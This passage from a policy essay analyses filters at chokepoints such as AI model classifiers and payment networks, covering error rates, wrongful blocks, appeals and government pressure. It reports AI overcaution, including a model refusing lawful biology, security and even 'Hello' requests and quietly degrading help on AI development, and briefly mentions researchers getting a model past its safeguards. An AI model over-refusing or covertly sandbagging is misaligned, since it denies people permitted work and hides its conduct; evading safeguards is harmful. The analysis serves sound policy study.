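How long a ban delays someone depends on whether an open-weight model can already do the task, as one can with phishing emails. If none can, the ban can delay the user until one catches up. That may be long enough, for example, for software companies to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

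Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. A cloud company that rents out this hardware is another operator that can refuse the user, although it may be unable to see what the model is doing. Smaller models don't need such hardware but are usually less capable. Some users will accept that, while others will look for a new account with a better model.

AI companies' reports are a poor source of evidence about this kind of displacement. OpenAI can sometimes tell that a user is preparing material for another model, but it can't watch that model run on the user's own computer. Police who seize a computer, or researchers who recover an attacker's files, are more likely to find out which model was used.

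### When a chokepoint prevents, delays or displaces

A chokepoint's operator can prevent an action if it controls something the action requires and acts in time. A stablecoin issuer can do this while the money is still at the address. A majority of Ethereum's validators could also do it by rejecting every block that contains a listed transaction, but there is no sign that they have.

If an action can go through any one of many operators, a filter that covers most of them only delays it. A short delay could defeat an agent racing to exploit a pricing error before anyone corrects it, but it would not stop an agent that can wait until tomorrow to sell stolen passwords. Agents can also keep resubmitting a request automatically, so a delay that would make a person give up may not stop them.

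When there is a good substitute outside the filter, most of the activity moves there. Whether that helps depends on the substitute. Moving lawful users to a mixer that screens its deposits may reduce crime, but moving a phisher from a monitored model to one on a private computer makes the phisher harder to catch.

The collapse in Tornado Cash's use is weak evidence that filtering would stop harmful agents, because much of it seems to have come from people who feared the law or lost an easy way to use the program. Owners of lawful agents would probably also respond to the threat of prosecution. But criminals have already accepted that risk, and an agent that no longer follows anyone's instructions has no owner to deter.

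A controlled experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could hire testers to run a harmless imitation of an attack, such as sending phishing emails to volunteers at a company that had agreed to take part. Partway through, the model provider would ban a random half of the testers. The researchers would record how many in each group finished, how long they took and which services they switched to. They could repeat the test with and without access to open-weight models, and then block the testers' cloud accounts or payments instead. The ban would have delayed the testers if they finished two days late on the same kind of service, and displaced them if most finished within an hour on a downloaded model.

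Paid testers may be less determined than real criminals, so researchers would also need data on victims. Banks could report whether phishing losses fell after a large round of bans and how soon they rose again. If providers introduced new filters in some countries before others, researchers could compare losses in places with and without them. Providers could also share coded identifiers for banned users, which would show how often the same person turned up at another company. That would miss people who changed their identity or moved to their own computers, and the shared blacklist could lock out someone banned by mistake.

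## How often do filters block lawful activity?

Because harmful actions are rare, a filter can catch nearly all of them and still be wrong almost every time it blocks something. In a hypothetical example, AI agents send one million actions through a payment service, and 100 of them are harmful. The service's filter blocks 95% of the harmful actions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. That is 95 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2% of its blocks are correct.

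More generally, let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is *db*/(*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For at least half of the blocks in the example to be correct, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

| Filter | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Correct blocks |
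|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Error rate ten times lower (0.05%) | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| As above, but a person reviews each flagged action | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The last row assumes that reviewers release 98% of the harmless actions and mistakenly release 5% of the harmful ones. Review improves accuracy more than the better filter does, but at five minutes each, 5,095 reviews take about 425 hours. If the million actions all arrived on one day, the service would need about 53 reviewers, and 4,900 harmless actions would wait until someone released them.

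A given error rate also disrupts agents more than people, because agents take many steps to finish a job. If each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, an agent that takes 200 steps has a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. If the chance per step is 0.05%, the overall chance is still almost 10%.

### Error rates that Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published several figures for its misuse classifiers, all from its own measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of queries in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, compared with 0.38% for a system that Anthropic researchers described in 2025.

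Part of the method works like the review in the example, with software in place of the reviewers. A first check that uses little compute screens every query and passes some to a more accurate check. Out of 10,000 queries, about 550 get the second check and five end in a refusal. However, much of the fall from 0.38% may have come from different settings or traffic rather than the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design.

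The 0.05% figure covers all refusals, including correct ones, so at most 500 queries per million were wrongly refused. The real number could be much lower.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader filters. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless queries. This per-session rate can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If a typical session had 40 queries, a 5% chance of the safeguards triggering at least once would correspond to about 0.13% of queries.

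Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that November's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If cybersecurity and biology account for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Calculating an error rate from these reductions would also require the starting block rate and the share of blocks that were correct.

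Outside tests of Fable 5 found much more blocking on scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. If the testers counted each blocked question as a wrong answer, the filter must have blocked about 40% of the questions. Answering exam questions is lawful, so nearly all of these would be wrongful blocks. However, few ordinary users ask many graduate-level science questions, so the result reflects scientists' experience more than the average user's.

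In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with the wide safety margin described earlier, because waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In November 2026, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

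The quoted passage leaves unclear whether the classifiers missed too much misuse or blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic could presumably have widened the margin again but didn't, which suggests that either the extra false alarms would have made the models much less useful or even a wide margin would have missed too much misuse.

### Security and biology researchers

Most of the lawful work that filters block resembles an attack. Anthropic's list of activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop includes penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, and bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic also blocks "a large fraction" of requests in a lower-risk group that includes scanning publicly accessible systems.

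One tightening of these filters seems to have achieved little. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Yet many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Attackers could therefore get the same information elsewhere, although the classifier may also have stopped variants of the technique that would have revealed more.

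Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The filter blocked requests from people who wanted help understanding their symptoms or lab results. Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation, said the model refused inputs like "Hello", according to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a June 2026 news story. This is a single report, and other material in the session may have caused the refusals.

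The August update was meant to unblock everyday questions, but it left professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. Anthropic explains that good and bad purposes are hard to separate in these fields. Scientists must grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's own researchers had fewer restrictions. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results from the company's Mythos and Opus models at a time when it blocked life-science research in its most capable model.

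Verified users can now avoid some of these blocks. Besides the cybersecurity programme described earlier, Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser biology filters for professionals. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in either field to apply for Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable but without its strong safeguards in those two subjects. Pogorelec adds that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos to scan code through a separate product, Claude Security. These routes suit a drug company or a security firm better than a student or an independent researcher with no organisation to apply through.

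### Steam, itch.io and the card networks

In July 2025, the online game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid lawful adult games after pressure on their payment processors. Valve's Steam is the dominant shop for PC games, and Itch.io is a smaller one that many students and independent developers use.

On 11 July, the campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Japan Credit Bureau, Paysafe and Discover. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the group asked the companies to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group said that Steam and itch.io hosted hundreds of rape and incest games, basing this claim on tags added by users. 404 Media asked the co-signing organisations whether they had tried to verify the claim, and got no answer.

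Four days later, Steam changed its rules for developers. The letter may not have caused the change, because payment companies could have contacted Valve earlier. PC Gamer's *Steam's got a new rule* quotes the rule, which bans content that "may violate the rules and standards" of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers. The only guidance was that this applied particularly to "certain kinds of adult only content", so a developer would have to guess which company's standards mattered and what they prohibited.

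Steam removed some adult games. Later in July, itch.io hid its adult games from search and removed some, citing the same pressure. The effects went well beyond the games that Collective Shout had complained about. A teacher on New York University's games programme told 404 Media that itch.io's search no longer showed any game flagged as sensitive, including games that dealt with a difficult topic but had no sexual content.

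Mastercard denied responsibility for the removals, saying in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". It said it required merchants to prevent unlawful purchases, including those of illegal adult content. Visa likewise said its policy was to process legal transactions and it made no moral judgements about them. PC Gamer notes that the removed games were legal in the United States, though some may have broken other countries' laws.

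Valve disputed Mastercard's account. In a reply published by GamingOnLinux (2025), the company said it had explained to payment processors its policy of trying to sell only games that are legal to distribute. Valve said the processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

Both accounts could be true. Mastercard writes rules that processors and banks apply to shops, so it need not have ordered anyone to remove a particular game. A processor that fears a penalty for harming the brand has a reason to refuse games that Mastercard might have accepted, much as Ethereum's relays filtered more than the law clearly required. But a rule against damaging the brand is much broader than the law, so it is hard to reconcile with a promise to allow all lawful purchases.

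By early August 2025, itch.io was restoring free adult games to its search results. A free game needs no card payment, so hiding it seems to go beyond any rule about payments. But itch.io may have hidden free games to protect the whole shop, because Collective Shout had asked payment companies to cut off entire platforms, not just individual sales. Mastercard's statement did not withdraw the rule the processors had cited, but the US government has since pressed financial companies not to turn away lawful customers.

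### Three routes to overreach

In these cases, filters blocked lawful activity in three different ways. A classification error blocks something the operator would have preferred to allow. A vague rule leads to overreach when the people who must apply it read it broadly to stay safe. In a deliberate extension, the operator chooses to block another category of lawful activity.

| Case | Route | Reason |
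|---|---|---|
| "Hello" blocked for a disease modeller | Classification error | A greeting belongs to no restricted category |
| Routine coding blocked after June 2026 | Classification error | Anthropic classes debugging as benign |
| Everyday health questions blocked until August 2026 | Classification error | Anthropic calls these false positives, though it chose to accept them |
| Steam's removals | Vague rule | Processors cited a risk to a brand, not a law |
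| Itch.io's hidden non-sexual games | Vague rule | The shop hid everything flagged as sensitive |
| PayPal and Venmo freezing a Persian poetry teacher's account | Vague rule | EFF blamed a risk-averse reading of sanctions |
| Authorised penetration testing | Deliberate extension | Anthropic's policy lists it as blocked |
| Professional virology and toxicology | Deliberate extension | Anthropic blocks research that could also help an attacker |
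| Building frontier language models | Deliberate extension | Anthropic added AI development to its safeguards |

The last case is the clearest example of a filter being extended to a new subject. The programmer Simon Willison writes that the system card for Fable 5, the model's technical documentation, contained a policy on "requests targeting frontier LLM development". The model would identify these requests and give less effective help without telling the user. Open-source researchers and many AI safety experts objected. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. Users would be told when a flagged request went to an older model, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic continued to restrict this category of request, though Willison wanted it to stop.

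More accurate classifiers would mainly help people like Famulare. Anthropic's blocks on AI development would remain even if its classifiers became perfectly accurate, because those blocks are intentional. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for them, as it does for restricting virology. Better software also wouldn't have helped Steam's developers, who needed a clearer rule.

### Are wrongful blocks cheap to correct?

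Defenders of filtering have a good reply to the base-rate example, which is that many errors are tolerable if each is quick to correct. Suppose each of the 95 harmful actions would have cost somebody $10,000. Blocking them saves $950,000, so the filter is worth having as long as each of the 5,000 wrongful blocks costs less than $190. Those blocks waste about 42 hours in total if the owner of a blocked agent can fix each one in 30 seconds, but they add up to 27 years of delay if each takes two days to resolve.

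The reply works fairly well for blocked requests to a model. Anthropic's help pages say that most requests blocked by the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 may get an answer from a less capable model instead. On a test of agents called Agents' Last Exam, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much diversion lowered the pass rate. Still, diversion often made the agent's work somewhat worse but rarely made it worthless. Falling back to a weaker model is least useful to a researcher who needs the stronger one.

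Few people could have sought a correction under Fable 5's original policy on AI development, because anyone who got worse help would probably have blamed the model or their own instructions. Public protest changed that policy within days. The broad biology filter took longer to correct. Fable 5 had been available for about 40 days by the August update, not counting the period in June when Anthropic suspended it under a government order.

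The evidence on appeals against account bans is much less reassuring. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 of those bans on appeal, granting about 3% of the appeals. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, about 0.1% of the bans were mistaken. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 47,000 bans were mistaken. That estimate may be too high, because innocent users are probably more likely to appeal, but reviewers may also have rejected some valid appeals, which would make it too low. The figures also don't include how long each person waited, so they aren't evidence that mistaken bans did little harm before they were reversed.

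Valve had an unusually good chance of getting a payment decision corrected, because it is large and could argue its case directly to the processors, but they rejected its argument that the games were legal. Independent developers were in a weaker position because they had no contract with the companies that made the decision. Developers on itch.io could lose sales each week their games were missing from search results, even if the shop later restored the games.

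### Figures that would settle the question

To measure how often a classifier blocks lawful activity, its operator could publish the number of requests it checked and blocked on each subject, and let independent experts examine a random sample of the blocked requests. If the experts judged 900 out of a sample of 1,000 to be lawful, the share of all blocked requests that were lawful would probably be between 88% and 92%. The operator would have to protect users' privacy, and the experts would need to see enough of each conversation to judge its purpose. The experts should also record whether each lawful request broke the operator's stated policy, to separate classification errors from deliberate restrictions.

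Missed harm is harder to measure by sampling. In the example at the start of this section, five harmful actions got through along with roughly 995,000 harmless ones, so an auditor would have to read about 200,000 to find one. Companies can hire people to attack the filter instead. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers made about 198,000 attempts on their classifier and found one serious weakness. A company should publish such test results next to its false-alarm rate, since it can lower that rate by making the filter less strict.

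The number of people affected matters as well as the number of blocks. If 5,000 wrongful blocks fall on 5,000 people, each is mildly inconvenienced, but if they fall on 50 virologists, those 50 may be unable to use the service. Operators could report how many users were blocked repeatedly, how many of those appealed or applied for verified access, and how long they waited. The median and longest waits for appeals would show how quickly mistakes are corrected. Operators could also review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, which would narrow the range between 1,700 and 47,000.

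Card networks and payment processors could publish how many products they have asked shops to remove, which rules they cited, and how many products later returned. Shops could list the affected games. Lawyers could then check whether each game was legal in the countries where it was sold, and developers could see what the rules prohibit.

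## Who gains control over the filters?

If a payment company can cut off thieves, a government may ask it to cut off a newspaper the government dislikes. Critics of filtering warn that officials and campaigners can push infrastructure companies into refusing lawful customers, and this has happened several times. Critics also expect that building a filter will attract more of this pressure. That is much harder to show, because card companies and web hosts have always been able to close accounts, and officials can pressure a company that has no filter.

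### WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point

In late November 2010, the website WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. Within ten days Amazon had stopped hosting the site, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. Amazon acted after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted it, though it denied that this was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called WikiLeaks' conduct illegal, but the department had sent it to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything. The companies were still refusing to serve WikiLeaks in January 2011, when the Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on the OFAC sanctions list.

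WikiLeaks later said the cut-off had cost it 95% of its revenue. In July 2011 an Icelandic company, DataCell, tried to reopen card donations through Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland, and Valitor shut the service down almost immediately. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in April 2013 that Valitor had broken its contract and ordered it to restore the service within 15 days or pay 800,000 krónur (about $6,800) a day. Because the case was about the contract, the judges didn't have to decide whether American officials had pressured anyone. A customer with an enforceable contract can evidently fight a cut-off, but DataCell needed 21 months to win.

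Operation Choke Point began in 2013 as a US Justice Department investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. Some of the fraud was real, and Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored clear signs of fraud by merchants whose payments it handled.

Meanwhile the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of about 30 kinds of merchant it associated with high risk. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful trades such as gun shops, tobacco sellers and coin dealers. It didn't forbid banks to serve them, but a bank that had read it and heard about the subpoenas could reasonably decide that a coin dealer's fees weren't worth risking an investigation, which is the calculation Kreimer described.

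The Republican staff of a House committee concluded in 2014 that the Justice Department wanted to choke off lawful businesses, but the department's own ethics office found no evidence of that a year later. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and in 2017 the Justice Department called Operation Choke Point misguided and said it was over. No reliable count exists of the lawful businesses that lost accounts because of it. Still, the operation shows how a campaign against fraud can put pressure on legal trades even if nobody planned it.

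### Where persuasion becomes coercion

In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a classified-ads website that carried adult ads. He asked the companies to "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards there, and mentioned the federal money-laundering law. Within days, both companies stopped allowing card payments on the site.

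In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that Sheriff Dart's letters to the card networks were unconstitutional coercion, because he had used his office to threaten the companies with legal trouble. The court ruled this way even though a sheriff doesn't regulate card networks and Dart said he was only expressing an opinion. A Visa executive had stated that the company did not feel threatened, but the court gave this little weight because a company has reasons not to admit that an official intimidated it.

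The judges ordered Dart to stop, but Visa and Mastercard weren't defendants, so the ruling couldn't make them serve Backpage again. Backpage was a much less sympathetic customer than the coin dealers. In 2018 federal authorities seized the site, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. Dart may have been right about Backpage, but the ruling means he should have left the matter to prosecutors and a court.

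The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the jawboning case mentioned earlier. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that the regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a group as forcefully as they like and urge companies to drop it, as long as they don't threaten the companies. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider:

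- the wording and tone of the message;
- whether the official has power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the message mentioned harmful consequences for refusing.

No single factor decides a case. Dart lost even though he had no regulatory power over Visa. Officials can still enforce the law. Some of the insurance Vullo was investigating was illegal, and the NRA's case depended on her allegedly offering leniency in exchange for dropping a speaker.

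The NRA's Supreme Court win did it little practical good. In July 2025 a lower appeals court threw out its claim against Vullo because the law in 2018 had not been clear enough for her to know that she was breaking it.

### Cloudflare's account of copycat demands

These cases show that pressure on infrastructure companies can work, but not that filtering attracts such pressure. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Cloudflare, which dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. In an August 2022 blog post, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, and its head of public policy, Alissa Starzak, wrote that after both decisions many more authoritarian governments tried to get Cloudflare to withdraw its security services from human rights groups, "often citing the language from our own justification back to us".

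The mechanism is plausible. A company that has never dropped a customer over content can refuse every government's request on the same grounds. Once it has made an exception, the next government can argue that it deserves one too.

But this is the company's own account, and it gave no numbers and named no governments. Cloudflare also had a motive to make this claim, because activists were urging it to drop the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, and the post helped explain why it hadn't. It dropped the forum three days later. The company was growing fast in those years, so it would probably have received more demands anyway. A rise in demands also doesn't mean that governments got what they asked for.

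Even if the account is accurate, it is mostly evidence against discretionary decisions. Prince told his staff in 2017 that he had dropped the Daily Stormer because he "woke up in a bad mood". A government could easily ask Cloudflare to drop its enemies' sites too. It would have a weaker argument if Cloudflare had been following a narrow published rule, such as removing only pages that steal passwords.

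### Export controls on two AI models

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the controls to every location outside the United States and to all foreign persons, including those living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

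The two sides disagree about whether this was justified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a serious flaw, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power.

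The law is also unsettled. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises similar doubts. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, apparently before any court had considered them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

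By then Anthropic had changed its filter. It says it worked closely with the government to train the new classifier described in the previous section. Anthropic doesn't describe the classifier as a condition for getting its models back, but the classifier blocks exactly the behaviour the government had complained about. The company also promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards. American officials therefore influenced what Fable 5 refuses to do for users everywhere, without publishing a rule.

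Calling this capture would be an exaggeration. Anthropic had built the filter to prevent cyberattacks, and the change served that purpose, though badly. There is no sign that officials asked Anthropic to block a political opponent's agent. The letter was also far too blunt to single out an opponent, because it shut off an entire model, for a hospital's programmers as well as a burglar's agent. The episode does show how quickly a government can get a company that controls access to a valuable model to do what it wants.

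### Voluntary testing before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before release, and it explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare reports that a signing ceremony for an earlier draft was cancelled hours before it was due to start. One concern about that draft was that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. The final version shortened the government's access from 90 days. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) gives the new limit as 30 days and calls the resulting arrangement "de facto" licensing.

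OpenAI's case is the best evidence for that description. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that on 26 June, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch. On 8 July, news reports said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor.

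Conner wrote both analyses and works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, so they aren't two independent opinions. But the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. It called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that its informality makes it worse than real licensing, because companies can't easily trace or dispute a decision. An article in Just Security had argued in June that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a basis in statute. That may be true, but a court can't strike down a permit system that exists only as informal requests unless a company is willing to refuse one and sue.

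The Center for American Progress warns of a hypothetical case in which a president secretly gives one party's campaign early access to a new model and denies it to the other. It accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. As far as the public record shows, the government has used its influence to decide when companies release models and to whom, not which actions an agent may take. But officials who review a model's safeguards before release are well placed to ask for changes to them, and outsiders would have trouble finding out if they did.

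### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In June the government wanted Anthropic to put more restrictions on its model, but four months earlier it had wanted fewer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted those limits removed. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Law&Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026) reports that a government lawyer later conceded that this announcement had "no legal effect". Days after the announcement, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which keeps its products out of defence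 work.

The Pentagon used two different laws, so two courts reviewed its actions, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Permanently blocked the designation | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
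| Was there a real security risk? | No articulable basis for fearing sabotage | Yes, because Claude might refuse a military task |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

Judge Rita Lin in California relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Hegseth. MeriTalk notes that the ruling still lets the Pentagon lawfully choose a different AI supplier. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. By this reasoning, a provider's ability to filter is a security risk to a customer that depends on its model.

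On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360, it warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not announced whether it would do so by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

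Neither ruling settles who may control a model's filters. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. EFF, which filed briefs supporting Anthropic, also objects to leaving limits on mass surveillance to private contract talks and wants Congress to set them by law.

This was a dispute between a supplier and a very large customer, so it is weak evidence about filters on other people's agents, such as a bank refusing an agent's payment. But it does show that a provider can resist, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though doing so lost it defence work. A smaller company, or one that depended more on government contracts, might have given in quietly.

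### When the government orders neutrality

Governments can also use their power over infrastructure to stop companies from refusing customers. In August 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directing federal regulators to act against banks that turn customers away because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business activities. Regulators had to remove "reputation risk", the idea that a customer might embarrass the bank, from the guidance they use to supervise banks. They also had to look for banks with past or present policies of turning customers away on these grounds, and could fine them. The order cites Operation Choke Point as one of the abuses it is meant to correct.

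As written, the order protects the people whom defenders of neutral infrastructure worry about, including coin dealers and legal bookshops. But its origins were partly political. Two days before signing it, Trump said on television that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had refused to take his deposits. JPMorgan said it doesn't close accounts for political reasons. The regulators who enforce the order answer to the president in practice, and they can choose which complaints to pursue. Six months later, the same administration was telling military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, so it doesn't object to political exclusion in principle.

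A penalty for refusing customers changes the calculation in Kreimer's argument, in which a company drops a doubtful customer when the expected penalty for serving them, *qL*, exceeds the revenue, *r*. If the company also faces a chance *s* of a penalty *M* for refusing, it will refuse only if *qL* is greater than *r* + *sM*. In the earlier example, *qL* was $20 per customer and *r* was $10, so the company dropped everyone. If it also faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 fine for a wrongful refusal, dropping a customer would cost it $10 in revenue and an expected $50 in fines, so it would serve all 10,000, including the two criminals.

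Fear of the fair banking order could therefore make banks keep customers they have good reason to suspect, especially well-connected ones. The order probably doesn't affect a bank that blocks all outside AI agents, as Citi does, since such a rule doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or line of business. But a bank that blocked only the purchasing agents of gun shops would be taking a real risk under the order.

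### Courts, competition and transparency

Courts corrected several of these abuses, but slowly. Backpage waited five months for its ruling, Anthropic waited six months for its victory in California, and the users of Tornado Cash waited more than two years. A company with a strong balance sheet can survive such a delay, but a small business whose agent can't pay suppliers probably can't. The time limits and appeals discussed earlier therefore matter more to such a business than a constitutional right does.

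A customer also has to prove that an official caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts, because they couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused particular removals. Customers of payment companies and AI providers would often have the same difficulty, because the evidence is in other people's emails.

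Competition works faster, but it doesn't always work. During the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or switch to a competitor. Ethereum's validators moved to new relays in 2023 while the sanctions were still in force. WikiLeaks had far fewer options, because Visa and Mastercard together handled most card payments. Switching also doesn't help if all the competitors fear the same official, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that pressure on one company can change what another does. A provider in another country might be beyond the American government's reach, but its own government could pressure it too.

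The other two remedies depend on transparency, even though transparency can't itself reverse a refusal. Customers can't sue over pressure they don't know about, and they can't choose the provider that resists more without knowing which one that is. The secrecy of the US testing framework is therefore a problem even for people who trust this administration. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a reasonable compromise in which the government keeps the tests classified but publishes the threshold at which a model becomes subject to review.

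### A record that would test the claim of capture

The known cases are a biased sample. They became public because somebody sued, complained or boasted, whereas a private phone call from an official to a company usually leaves no trace, whether or not the company gives in. The cases show that officials sometimes direct companies' refusals, but not how often.

A log of government requests would help, if it included informal ones. For each request, an infrastructure company could record:

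- the date, the agency, and whether it came as an order, a letter or a call;
- the legal basis, if the official gave one;
- the customer, action or change of rule that the official wanted;
- any mention of consequences for refusing;
- what the company did, and whether it had already been planning to do it.

The company could publish totals every six months and release the details once an investigation is over. Agencies should keep a matching log, because each side has reasons to leave things out. An auditor could then compare that log with the company's records.

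To find out whether filters attract demands, researchers could compare the number of demands a company received before and after it introduced a filter. Suppose a cloud provider received 40 demands in the year before it added a filter and 100 in the year after, while its number of customers doubled. Demands per customer rose by only a quarter. If a similar provider without a filter had the same rise, the filter probably wasn't the reason. Cloudflare could run a similar test by counting the demands it received from each country in the months around August 2017 and August 2019.

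A rise in demands is not enough to show capture. Researchers would also need to know how many of the 100 requests fell outside the filter's published purpose, and how many of those the provider granted. If 30 had nothing to do with cybercrime and the provider refused 28 of them, the filter attracted attempts at misuse, but most failed. If the provider granted 25 of the 30, most of them without a legal order, then officials were directing the filter.

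## Inclusion lists: rules that oblige a network to carry valid transactions

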